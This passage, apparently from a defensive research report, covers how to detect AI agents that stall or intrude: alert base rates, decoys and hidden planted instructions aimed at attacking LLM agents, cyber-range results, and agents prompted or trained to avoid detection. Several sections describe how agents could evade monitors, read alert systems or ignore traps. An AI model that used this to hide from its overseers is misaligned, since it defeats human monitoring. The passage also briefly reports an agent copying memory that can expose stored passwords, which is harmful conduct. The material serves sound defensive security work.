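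The largest set of figures comes from the security company Intezer. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from corporate security systems, about 73,000 of them related to workplace AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without a compromise, and 0.02% as real attacks.

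On those figures, there were only about 15 real attacks. The ones Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none of the real attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. One detection at a single customer produced 55% of all alerts rated critical, but the cause was only a developer's agent setting up a command-line environment.

These figures cover AI activity in general, so they don't show how many of the agents were stuck. They also come from a company that sells automated alert handling. The 94.1% is not a false-positive rate, because it leaves out harmless sessions that raised no alert, but it does show that detection rules written before agents were common can have very low precision when agents do ordinary work.

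Precision looks much higher among cases that people have already selected. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 incidents that its response team had tagged as involving AI in the year to June 2026. Of these, 34 were hostile activity, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered alarms, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. About 40% were hostile, compared with 0.02% of Intezer's AI-related alerts. The two companies define their categories differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the earlier screening, which raised the base rate of hostile cases in Sophos' sample.

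Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a related problem under controlled conditions. They wanted to find agents that employees run without approval, whether or not these do any harm. For each agent, they argue, there can be a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves in exactly the same way but connects to an ordinary service instead of a language model. If a detector f uses only behaviour β, and two programs a and b behave identically, then

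β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

When a harmless program behaves the same way as a malicious agent, as its "twin", a detector must flag both or neither. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three twins, on a Windows laptop. They tested two simple rules for flagging programs that kept an encrypted connection open while running commands. Both rules flagged all three twins and the installation of an ordinary software package. One rule caught nine of the 12 agents with 69% precision, and the other caught ten with 71% precision.

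Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because 57% of the programs in the test were agents. The better rule caught 83% of the agents and flagged 44% of the harmless workloads, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If only 1% of the programs on a company's computers were agents, about 2% of the programs it flagged would be agents. The researchers chose the twins to be difficult and the test was small, so the 83% and 44% are not reliable estimates for real companies.

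Canale and Soulis' own detector also checks which service a program is connected to, and it flagged none of the nine harmless workloads. That result overstates its reliability, because they had corrected the detector after earlier runs of the same test. More importantly, checking the connection would not separate hostile stalls from harmless ones, because an intruder's agent may connect to the same model as a customer's agent.

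### What to do with the alarm

Defenders can use a stall alarm to stop a wasteful run, to decide which sessions to review first, or to accuse an agent of an attack. These uses differ in what counts as a true alarm and in the consequences of a mistake.

For an operator who wants to stop wasted work, an alarm on any stall is correct, whoever caused the stall. The invented day has 12,005 stalls. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other sessions would raise about 12,560 alarms, almost the same number as before. Precision would be about 86% instead of 0.05%, because an alarm now counts as correct whenever the session stalled, whether or not it was part of an attack.

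A false alarm also does little harm if the first response is mild. OpenClaw warns before it blocks. OpenRouter lets a developer hand the next turn to a stronger model, which may get the agent moving again, and then return to the cheaper one. In research tasks, *Last Step Matters* found that restarting a run if the agent's confidence was low at the end worked better than intervening halfway.

If each review took five minutes, checking all 12,005 alarms would take about 1,000 hours, or a full working day for 125 analysts. A team that could review only 100 sessions a day would find a hostile one about every 20 days if it chose among the alarms at random, and about every 100 days if it chose among all sessions. This fivefold improvement is useful but not enough. With the independent second sign, the team could review all 33 flagged sessions in under three hours and find about three intruders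 a day.

Stalling is therefore better used as one term in a score than as a separate alarm. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst would tolerate, but cited research on power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that operators stop trusting a warning system well before half its alarms are false. If 1,999 of every 2,000 stall alarms were false, analysts would learn to close them unread, including the six real ones.

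An accusation needs much stronger evidence, because it may lead a defender to lock out a customer, report a company or discipline an employee. The evidence needed also depends on the response. If acting against an intruder prevents harm B, and acting against a harmless user causes harm C, then acting on an alarm with precision p is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At odds of 1 to 2,000, a response is justified only if the harm it prevents is more than 2,000 times the harm a mistake would cause. With the two independent signs, the odds are 1 to 10, so the harm prevented must be more than ten times as great. A short delay before the next login could easily pass that test, but closing the account might not.

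An alarm can also correctly flag a risky action but mislead defenders about its purpose. In one of Fishbein's cases, Cursor's agent copied a computer's memory in a way that can expose stored passwords, probably while trying to fix a fault. The company had good reason to stop it whether or not anyone meant harm.

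## Can decoys make an intruding agent stall where it will be seen?

Defenders need a second sign alongside a stall, and contact with a decoy could provide it. A decoy is a false system, file or credential that no legitimate user needs. A customer with an outdated password has little reason to try one, but an intruder looking for a way in may well.

Suppose that on the invented day with 100,000 sessions, four of the 10 hostile sessions touch a decoy, and three of those four keep working on it after the first failure. Among the harmless sessions, 20 touch a decoy and two of those keep working on it.

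| Sign | Hostile sessions | Harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall on any system | 6 | 11,999 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Any contact with a decoy | 4 | 20 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Repeated effort at a decoy | 3 | 2 | 15,000 | 60% |

The first contact has a likelihood ratio of 2,000, and persistence multiplies it by only 7.5. In this example, where an agent gets stuck is much stronger evidence than how many times it tries.

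The result depends mostly on the 20 harmless sessions that touch a decoy. If one harmless session in 100 did so, there would be about 1,000 such sessions, and precision would fall to 0.4%. A badly chosen decoy could cause this. In the invoice example, the accounts agent tried ten passwords on a "billing" account that did not exist. If the supplier had created a decoy account with that name, its own customer's agent would have set it off.

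Operators can use decoys as well. According to *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by the decoy vendor Tracebit, Anthropic uses them in its security programme, and Google DeepMind proposes them for detecting misaligned agents.

### Planted text and endless folders

The first experiments exploited agents' habit of following one path to its end. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted misleading text where legitimate users seldom look, such as logs, settings files and hidden comments in web pages. Some of it disguised real systems, some was bait to reveal an agent, and some was meant to delay or stop one. In 20 trials, PentestGPT consistently followed a promising folder through 250 nested folders to the bottom. The researchers also planted files that referred to one another in a loop. GPT-4o detected the loop but followed it again to double-check, and PentestGPT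 began to hallucinate hidden files after three cycles and hidden credentials after eight.

They then ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted items on each machine and three times without. With the items in place, the agent never found a first way in. This result is less impressive because the agent also failed to find one on three of the machines without the items. The researchers had also chosen the ten items from those that worked best in earlier tests.

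*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) had already described Mantis, a system that includes a service for delaying agents. Mantis places an easily exploited decoy beside the real services. Breaking into the decoy is good evidence of hostile intent. Once an agent does so, hidden instructions direct it to a file server that creates new folders for as long as the agent keeps opening them.

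The researchers tested three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines. In 143 of 150 runs with a file-server decoy, the delaying service held the agent until the end. The agent captured the real target in five runs. Agents usually reached the service after four or five rounds, and none tried to turn back. The researchers could also raise the attacker's costs by listing thousands of folders at once, since the model had to read the list.

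Each run lasted at most 30 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer the agents would have stayed. Mantis also depends on hidden instructions, which newer models often resist. Its second mode breaks into the attacker's machine, which raises legal and ethical problems that merely delaying the agent avoids.

### Decoys against current models

Researchers tested four newer designs in 2026. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first adapted 13 fixed tricks, mostly from the two earlier projects, to web applications with known critical flaws. The agents did not visibly respond to eight of them. Each of the other five wasted one or two of the agents' actions.

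The AgentSnare system instead builds its decoy while the agent explores. A small language model invents files and credentials that fit what the agent is looking for. Ordinary software stores them, so the agent finds the same contents if it checks again.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put one decoy page beside a page with a real flaw and adapted the decoy's replies to the agent's behaviour. They tested eight agents with two models each.

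In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads an application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans fake pages and credentials. A router monitors each visitor and marks it as a suspect if it sends a burst of requests for missing pages. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the router treats it as a confirmed attacker and sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers tested included ARTEX, an open-source framework that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

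Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tried a simpler design. A practice service leaked a real key that let visitors export protected records. Ghifiardi replaced that key with a fake one that blocked anyone who used it.

| Defence | Attacking models | Break-ins without it | Break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tricks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
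| AgentSnare | The same four | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, two DeepSeek V4 models | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Gingerbread House | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House | ARTEX with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 of 60 | 0 of 51 |
| Fake key | Qwen3.5 4B | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The AgentSnare rows show counts of model-application pairs, each attempted three times. The last ARTEX figure excludes nine tasks that had no valid run.

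Placement probably explains some of these differences. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the leaked key instead of in its place. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six calls. Each of the two decoy designs was tested in only one session, so the trial shows only that an agent can ignore such decoys. When the fake key replaced the real one, the agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions. AgentTrap likewise left an easily exploited flaw within reach, and most agents found it.

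The decoys may not have caused the fall in break-ins. Ghifiardi also tested the service with the leak closed and no decoy, and again the agent exported nothing in 20 sessions. The fake key therefore added detection but no measurable protection. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that simply blocks the visitors it confirms as attackers. Decoys confirmed the attacker in 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, and an attack on a predicted weak point did so in the other 28.

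Detection was fast, though. The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute.

### Is an agent in a decoy stalled?

Agents in these decoys often seemed to be making progress. AgentSnare absorbed 49.9% of the agents' tool calls, and 648 of their 724 valid claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. In 26 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the attack succeeded, but against the isolated copy. A transcript monitor looking for stalls would probably have missed many of these runs. Mantis' endless folders come closer to causing a true stall.

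It matters little to the target's owner whether the agent thinks it is succeeding, because the owner can log every request to a decoy either way. A stall at a decoy is useful mainly because it keeps the intruder there while people respond.

A decoy can also make the agent stop. Tracebit's decoy secret contains hidden text that triggers the model's own safety guardrails. *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a sharp drop in successful attacks across five models. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), the share of attacks that gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. An agent that stops this way leaves no long trail of failures, but if the decoy is set to raise an alarm when read, the alarm will already have gone off.

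### What if the agent recognises the decoy?

Some agents recognise decoys. In the AgentTrap experiment, the Claude models in three of the agents identified the decoy as an attempt to collect their credentials and refused to hand them over. Wang, Yu and Sun don't report how often this happened.

In a rough count, the researchers found a planted secret in ARTEX's output in 55 of 110 valid runs with decoys, including runs with a more elaborate version of the defence. ARTEX reported the secret as genuine in 30 of these runs and questioned it in seven. In the other 18, the secret appeared only in the raw output of its tools. In ten reports, ARTEX called some item a decoy or trap, but in five of them it still presented another planted secret as real.

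Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, but its break-ins still fell from 26 of 40 to 5 of 40 under the basic version of the defence. Touching a decoy sets off the alarm whether or not the agent believes the decoy is real, so an agent that opens a fake page to check it triggers the alarm. Roh and colleagues cite a study of 10,962 decisions by 21 models, described in Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), as evidence that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

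Expecting decoys also hinders the attacker. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to spot their planted items. This cut the items' success rate from 84% to about 11%, but the agent also rejected about half of the harmless material it read. In a talk about the Hugging Face breach at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Tracebit, OpenAI recommended decoys because an intruder has to wonder whether a credential will work or raise an alarm, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker."

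### Harmless agents and decoys

Decoys can also attract legitimate agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a fake one it found, and was blocked. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the first undermines the assumption that only attackers touch decoys.

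Roh and colleagues ran a harmless web crawler 117 times, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a rate of false confirmations of up to about 2.5%, or about 2,500 harmless sessions on the invented day. The crawler also only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

Among harmless agents, blocked ones are probably the most likely to find a decoy, since they tend to search more widely. None of these experiments placed a blocked harmless agent near a decoy, so the most important number in the likelihood ratio is still unknown. A stall and a decoy contact are also not independent signs, because a stall may lead a harmless agent to the decoy.

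Until someone measures this rate, a mild response is safer. Ghifiardi's system blocked a client for 15 minutes. In a separate cloud test, it refused the attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a decoy login, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. The Gingerbread House router never moves a visitor back from the fake application, so a customer sent there by mistake would keep using it.

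### Where does the agent go next?

An intruder that fails at a decoy may turn to a real service. In some of the Mantis runs, an agent that failed to exploit the web decoy moved on to the next most attractive service, which was the vulnerable one. Even with AgentSnare, only 57.2% of the actions agents took after first entering the decoy were inside it. The rest included calls to the real application.

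A wider search can also lead the agent to more decoys. In six of the tasks that ARTEX had completed without the defence, the Gingerbread House plan failed to predict the real weak point. The router still confirmed ARTEX in all six, because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another predicted point first.

In one of these cases, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload page that didn't exist. Under the router's rules, the resulting errors could make it a suspect but nothing more. The harmless crawler also became a suspect in two runs on an application with broken links. ARTEX's status changed only when it opened a decoy, 133 seconds into the attack.

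The experiments confirm that blocked intruders move on, but they don't measure whether a decoy makes an agent search more widely than an ordinary obstacle would. The tests also ran on isolated networks, so they can't show whether a delayed agent would turn to another company's systems.

### What do decoys cost to run?

The measured computing costs are modest. Planning the Gingerbread House decoys typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The more elaborate version, in which a language model adds decoys during the attack, cost almost $2 more per attacked run and brought no statistically significant improvement.

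AgentSnare's small model runs on a single graphics card and adds about 0.16 seconds to each command. If the defender rented a leading commercial model instead, each session would cost $0.72 to $3.61, and handling 32 simultaneous attackers would cost $81 to $485 an hour.

None of these experiments measured how much staff time it takes to keep decoys convincing as the real application changes, or to investigate people and agents that access them by mistake. Decoy systems also need their own security maintenance. Ghifiardi found two weaknesses in the software that monitored the trials, one of which could have let a visitor reach other internal machines.

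## Does the signal survive better agents and agents trained to avoid it?

Most of the stuck agents described so far ran on models that their makers have since replaced, and few had any reason to avoid notice. Newer agents may stall less often, their users may tell them to keep quiet, and developers may train them to avoid detectors. Each change would remove different traces, and an attacker would sacrifice much more to remove some than others.

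### Do stalls vanish or move?

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a cyber range, a practice network built to be attacked. The range simulates a company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours.

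AISI counted steps but not stalls, so a run that ended at step nine may have been stuck or may have run out of tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, which suggests that many runs were still making progress at 10 million. If most of the agents had been stuck by then, the extra tokens would mainly have produced more failed attempts.

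The same models made little progress on a second range, an industrial control system, where the newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon did better, completing the industrial system in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The five hours in that title must refer to an unusually fast run, because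 Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to break into Hugging Face in July, so an agent can succeed against a real company and still get nowhere on a better-defended network. The newer PentestGPT system showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with no stalls on three practice machines and no access at all on a longer one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware:

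| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol, success rate | GPT-6 Astra, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A failed attempt isn't necessarily a stall, but these results fit the idea that agents stall on harder targets as they improve. If so, the signal would fade first on weakly defended networks, where defenders need it most, because more agents would get in without getting stuck. Agents would still get stuck on well-defended networks.

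The number of stalled runs could rise even as the share of runs that stall falls. Suppose attackers launch 100 runs and 60 stall. If better agents cut the share to 20%, but attackers launch 500 runs because prices are low, 100 will stall.

Better agents may also keep causing errors after they stop stalling. Zorz quotes AISI's description of agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments and combined what they learned from different systems. An experiment that rules out an explanation is a new finding, so the agent hasn't stalled, but the server may still log an error. A defender who counts errors could therefore notice an agent that is making progress.

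These results don't show whether a defender would have noticed the agents, because almost no one was defending the ranges. Zero Energy had software that automatically blocked malicious activity on individual computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. In a comparison of open-weight models with the leading ones, AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

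Other researchers have noticed the same gap. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, after Claude Code solved each of their puzzles in under an hour. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) leaves to future work the question of how easily defenders could detect its agents. One exception is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), in which AI defenders worked against AI attackers. A later paper by several of the same researchers reports that the defenders cut the attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%.

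### Agents told to imitate quiet intruders

That later paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), also measured stealth. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitation attacked two test networks, an enterprise one of about 20 computers and a more strictly divided military one of about 15. The defender, either another copy of Opus 4.6 or the much smaller model alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, which lasted up to five and a half hours.

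There were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, network and defender. The researchers measured the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response:

| Group imitated | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 8 min | 90 min | No result |
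| APT29 | 121 min | 35 min | 35 min | 16 min |
| APT41 | 21 min | Never | 23 min | Never |
| APT44 | 49 min | 120 min | 10 min | No result |
| Lazarus | Never | Never | 14 min | No result |

The paper reports three undetected attackers in its text but lists four in its table. Three other runs gave no usable detection time because of a crash, a stalemate and a defender's session that ended early. In the 13 runs with a detection, the median time to detection was 30 minutes. The usual triggers were scanning and failed logins, which defenders have long used to catch automated tools.

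The APT29 imitation was the only one that the defenders detected in all four runs, even though its instructions described a group devoted to "ultra-stealth" that stays hidden for months or years. The general instructions for every attacker also ranked quiet methods ahead of noisy ones, yet the researchers saw none of the traditional evasion techniques that some of these groups are known for.

Four runs are too few to show that the instructions made no difference. An agent also can't reproduce a group's months of patience in an afternoon, and the instructions described a quiet group without making stealth the main goal. Balassone and colleagues leave prompts focused on stealth to future work.

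Attackers that stalled on the military network were very noisy. They couldn't get past its internal barriers and ended up scanning in repetitive loops. Some made tens of thousands of password guesses. The run with the most guesses, over 80,000, was one of the runs that alias2-mini never detected.

Early detection did not reliably stop the attack either. The fastest detection, at eight minutes, was followed by the most complete takeover, in which the attacker captured the defender's own machine. On the military network, no attacker took over a computer while the defence was running, however long detection took. Network layout and changing default passwords mattered more than detection speed. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attackers used unchanged default passwords to take over the defenders' own management software, which made their later commands look like routine administration.

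Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents' harness and alias2-mini, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks, but the paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics would probably benefit more from exaggerating its agents' skill than their noise, so its involvement is less reason to doubt the detection times than the claims about how well the agents imitated each group. A language model drafted the account of each run from the logs, and a person checked it.

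### Is the noise temporary?

Agents are often indiscreet when nobody mentions stealth. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), eight models attempted 14 security tasks five times each, for 560 runs. No model both solved the task and remained discreet in more than 54% of its runs. This figure doesn't measure stalling, because a run also counted against the model if the agent failed the task, leaked a password or damaged something. Three language models judged discretion by majority vote, and no human experts checked their judgments. The tasks also came from real cases where agents had been careless, so staying discreet may be harder in them than in ordinary work.

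Dawson and Wood suspect that training rewards agents for succeeding and seldom penalises them for the traces they leave, but they did not test this. McKerchar of Sophos makes a similar argument in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* about the Hugging Face intrusion, which he calls loud. He argues that models have no public collection of stealthy attacks to learn from, and that the rewards for programming tasks do not favour avoiding detection.

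Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, expects attacking agents to become quieter once somebody trains or prompts them to put staying hidden ahead of speed. He compares the known attacks by agents to penetration tests, which don't usually need to be secret, and calls the noise a property of the current generation, "not a law of nature".

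The two views are compatible, since McKerchar explains why agents are noisy now and Kramarz describes what would happen if that cause disappeared. They differ mainly in how hard they think the cause would be to remove. A lack of examples is a serious obstacle if agents can learn stealth only by imitation, but a smaller one if they can learn by trial and error. McKerchar himself mentions an attacker whose dozen agents tested more than 70 ways of avoiding security software within days, though he doesn't say how many worked. But that attacker was testing malware, and staying quiet through a whole intrusion is a longer and less predictable task.

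Prompting alone has not yet produced quiet agents in the published tests, but nobody has tried very hard to make them quiet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports that the attack frameworks now in use are noisy and easy to detect. It warns that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

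### Training against a detector

Researchers have studied agents that lose points when a defender detects them, but only in simulations with small decision-making programs, not language models. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), the simulated attacker lost 1 point for every action and 50 for an action the defender detected, and gained 100 for reaching its goal.

With these numbers, an action with probability q of detection loses the attacker 50q points on average, so a cautious attacker should accept up to 50q extra undetected steps to avoid it. For a 20% chance of detection, that is ten steps, and doubling the penalty would raise it to 20. An attacker trained this way becomes slower when the safe route is longer, but it still takes risks when the safe route is too long.

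*GAIL-PT* (2022) penalised a simulated attacker by 100 points for falling into a decoy, and the attacker learned to avoid it. But training lasted 20,000 rounds on each network, so the attacker had many chances to find the decoy. A real intruder usually can't practise on the victim's network, and the defender can move the decoys.

*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) generated new networks throughout training so that its simulated attackers couldn't memorise one layout. Each simulated computer kept a running detection level, and the defence responded when that level became too high. With all the defences active from the start, three simpler attacker designs had negative average scores on all four types of network. Penalties built up before these attackers reached anything valuable, which encouraged them to stop early. A more elaborate design had positive scores on all four types. When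 the researchers introduced the defences gradually, all four designs had positive scores on every type.

The attacker gained points for capturing important computers and lost points when it triggered a response, so it could be detected repeatedly and still finish with a positive score. The early stopping also matters for stalls, because an attacker that has learned to quit at the first sign of trouble leaves a defender very little to notice, though it also does less damage.

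These attackers could see how close each computer was to raising an alarm, which intruders normally can't. Hassan and colleagues argue that an attacker can't learn stealth without this kind of information, because it can't tell which actions led to the penalty. If they are right, defenders should keep alert thresholds and alert records private, which requires protecting the monitoring system itself. Balassone and colleagues describe one enterprise run in which the attacker got into the monitoring system and read more than 48,000 alerts.

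The same problem affects operators who train their own agents, since penalising what a monitor flags can remove the sign and leave the behaviour.

### Are some failures unavoidable?

Some errors come from poor judgement, and a better agent can avoid them. Others come from missing information. Suppose exactly one of 200 options will work, such as one combination of username and password, and the attacker can find it only by trying them in turn. The valid option is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. If it comes first, there are no failures, and if it comes last, there are 199. The expected number is

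(0 + 199) / 2 = 99.5

If the options really are indistinguishable, even a more intelligent agent will fail an average of 99.5 times before finding the right one. If the defender allows only four failures an hour, the search takes about 25 hours on average and almost 50 hours in the worst case. A faster model doesn't help, because the attacker spends nearly all of that time waiting.

A limit at the login page doesn't slow an attacker who can test guesses against stolen hashes. The argument also fails when the options aren't equally likely or when someone else has already done part of the search.

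**Prior knowledge.** Suppose the attacker knows that five options are more likely than the rest and that together they have a 50% chance of including the right one. If they do, the attacker fails twice on average before finding it. If they don't, the attacker fails all five times and then searches the other 195, for an average of 102 failures. The overall average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 102 = 52

At four failures an hour, that is an average of 13 hours, but half of all such searches end within the first hour.

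An attacker with a working leaked password doesn't need to search, so a limit on failures has no effect. This is the most serious exception because stolen credentials are common.

**Informative errors.** Suppose the 200 options are combinations of 20 usernames and ten passwords. If the login page shows the same message for every failure, as in the invoice example, the attacker fails 99.5 times on average. If the page reveals when a username is valid, the attacker can find the username first, after an average of 9.5 failures, and then the password, after an average of 4.5 more. Those 14 failures take three and a half hours.

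**Shared findings.** Ten agents that divide the list between them still cause 99.5 failures on average. But if the defender allows each source four failures an hour, the group can make 40 an hour and will finish in about two and a half hours. If the limit is four an hour for the whole login page, the search takes 25 hours again. Such a limit would need care, because an attacker could use it to shut out legitimate users. Once one agent has found the answer, the next doesn't need to search. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target.

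| Attacker's situation | Expected failures | Expected time at four failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No information, one source | 99.5 | 25 hours |
| 50% chance that the answer is among five options | 52 | 13 hours |
| Errors reveal valid usernames | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Ten agents, a separate limit for each | 99.5 | 2.5 hours |
| Ten agents, one shared limit | 99.5 | 25 hours |
| Working credential, or another agent's answer | 0 | No delay |

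The numbers are invented, but they show that better agents gain mostly by needing fewer trials. A capable agent may work out from other evidence which five options are likely, or notice a small difference between two error messages. The calculation covers only one obstacle. An intrusion may involve several searches, or none if the attacker finds a flaw that bypasses the login page.

A 25-hour delay wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted longer than that, and an agent uses few tokens while it waits. OpenAI's research model had also been trained to be persistent. The delay is useful because it gives people time to respond. The fastest undetected full takeover in the Balassone experiment took 84 minutes, about one-eighteenth of that delay.

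### Which traces are cheap to lose?

An attacker who wants to be quiet would presumably start with the traces that are easiest to remove. These estimates are based on the simulations, the search example, and the earlier experiments on loops and decoys.

| Trace | What the attacker gives up by losing it |
|---|---|
| Identical requests repeated in a loop | Almost nothing, since a small change to the harness can block them |
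| Thousands of guesses with little chance of success | Very little, since they rarely achieve anything |
| Bursts of activity at machine speed | Time, in proportion to the slowdown |
| Failures while searching for something unknown | Time, if the defender enforces a limit and the attacker has no better information |
| Contact with decoys | Time spent checking, and some real opportunities |
| Changes that the attack itself requires, such as access to protected data | The goal, although a valid account can make these changes look routine |

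The first two traces are the clearest signs of a stall, but they are also the easiest for an agent to avoid leaving. A rule that detects loops or bulk guessing will probably work best against careless attackers and harmless agents. The later traces are less specific to stuck agents, but a defender can do more to slow the searches that leave them, by using uniform error messages, changing passwords after a leak and setting limits that cover many sources.

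To detect a slow search, the defender also has to count failed logins over a longer period. Javed and Paxson's rule, which flags 20 failed logins at one server within an hour, would never flag an attacker who makes four an hour. That attacker would accumulate up to 96 failures in a day, and a sequential test of logins doesn't depend on how quickly they arrive. But an automated job that tries an outdated password every 15 minutes would also fail 96 times a day. The defender could tell the two apart more easily by counting how many different accounts each one tries.
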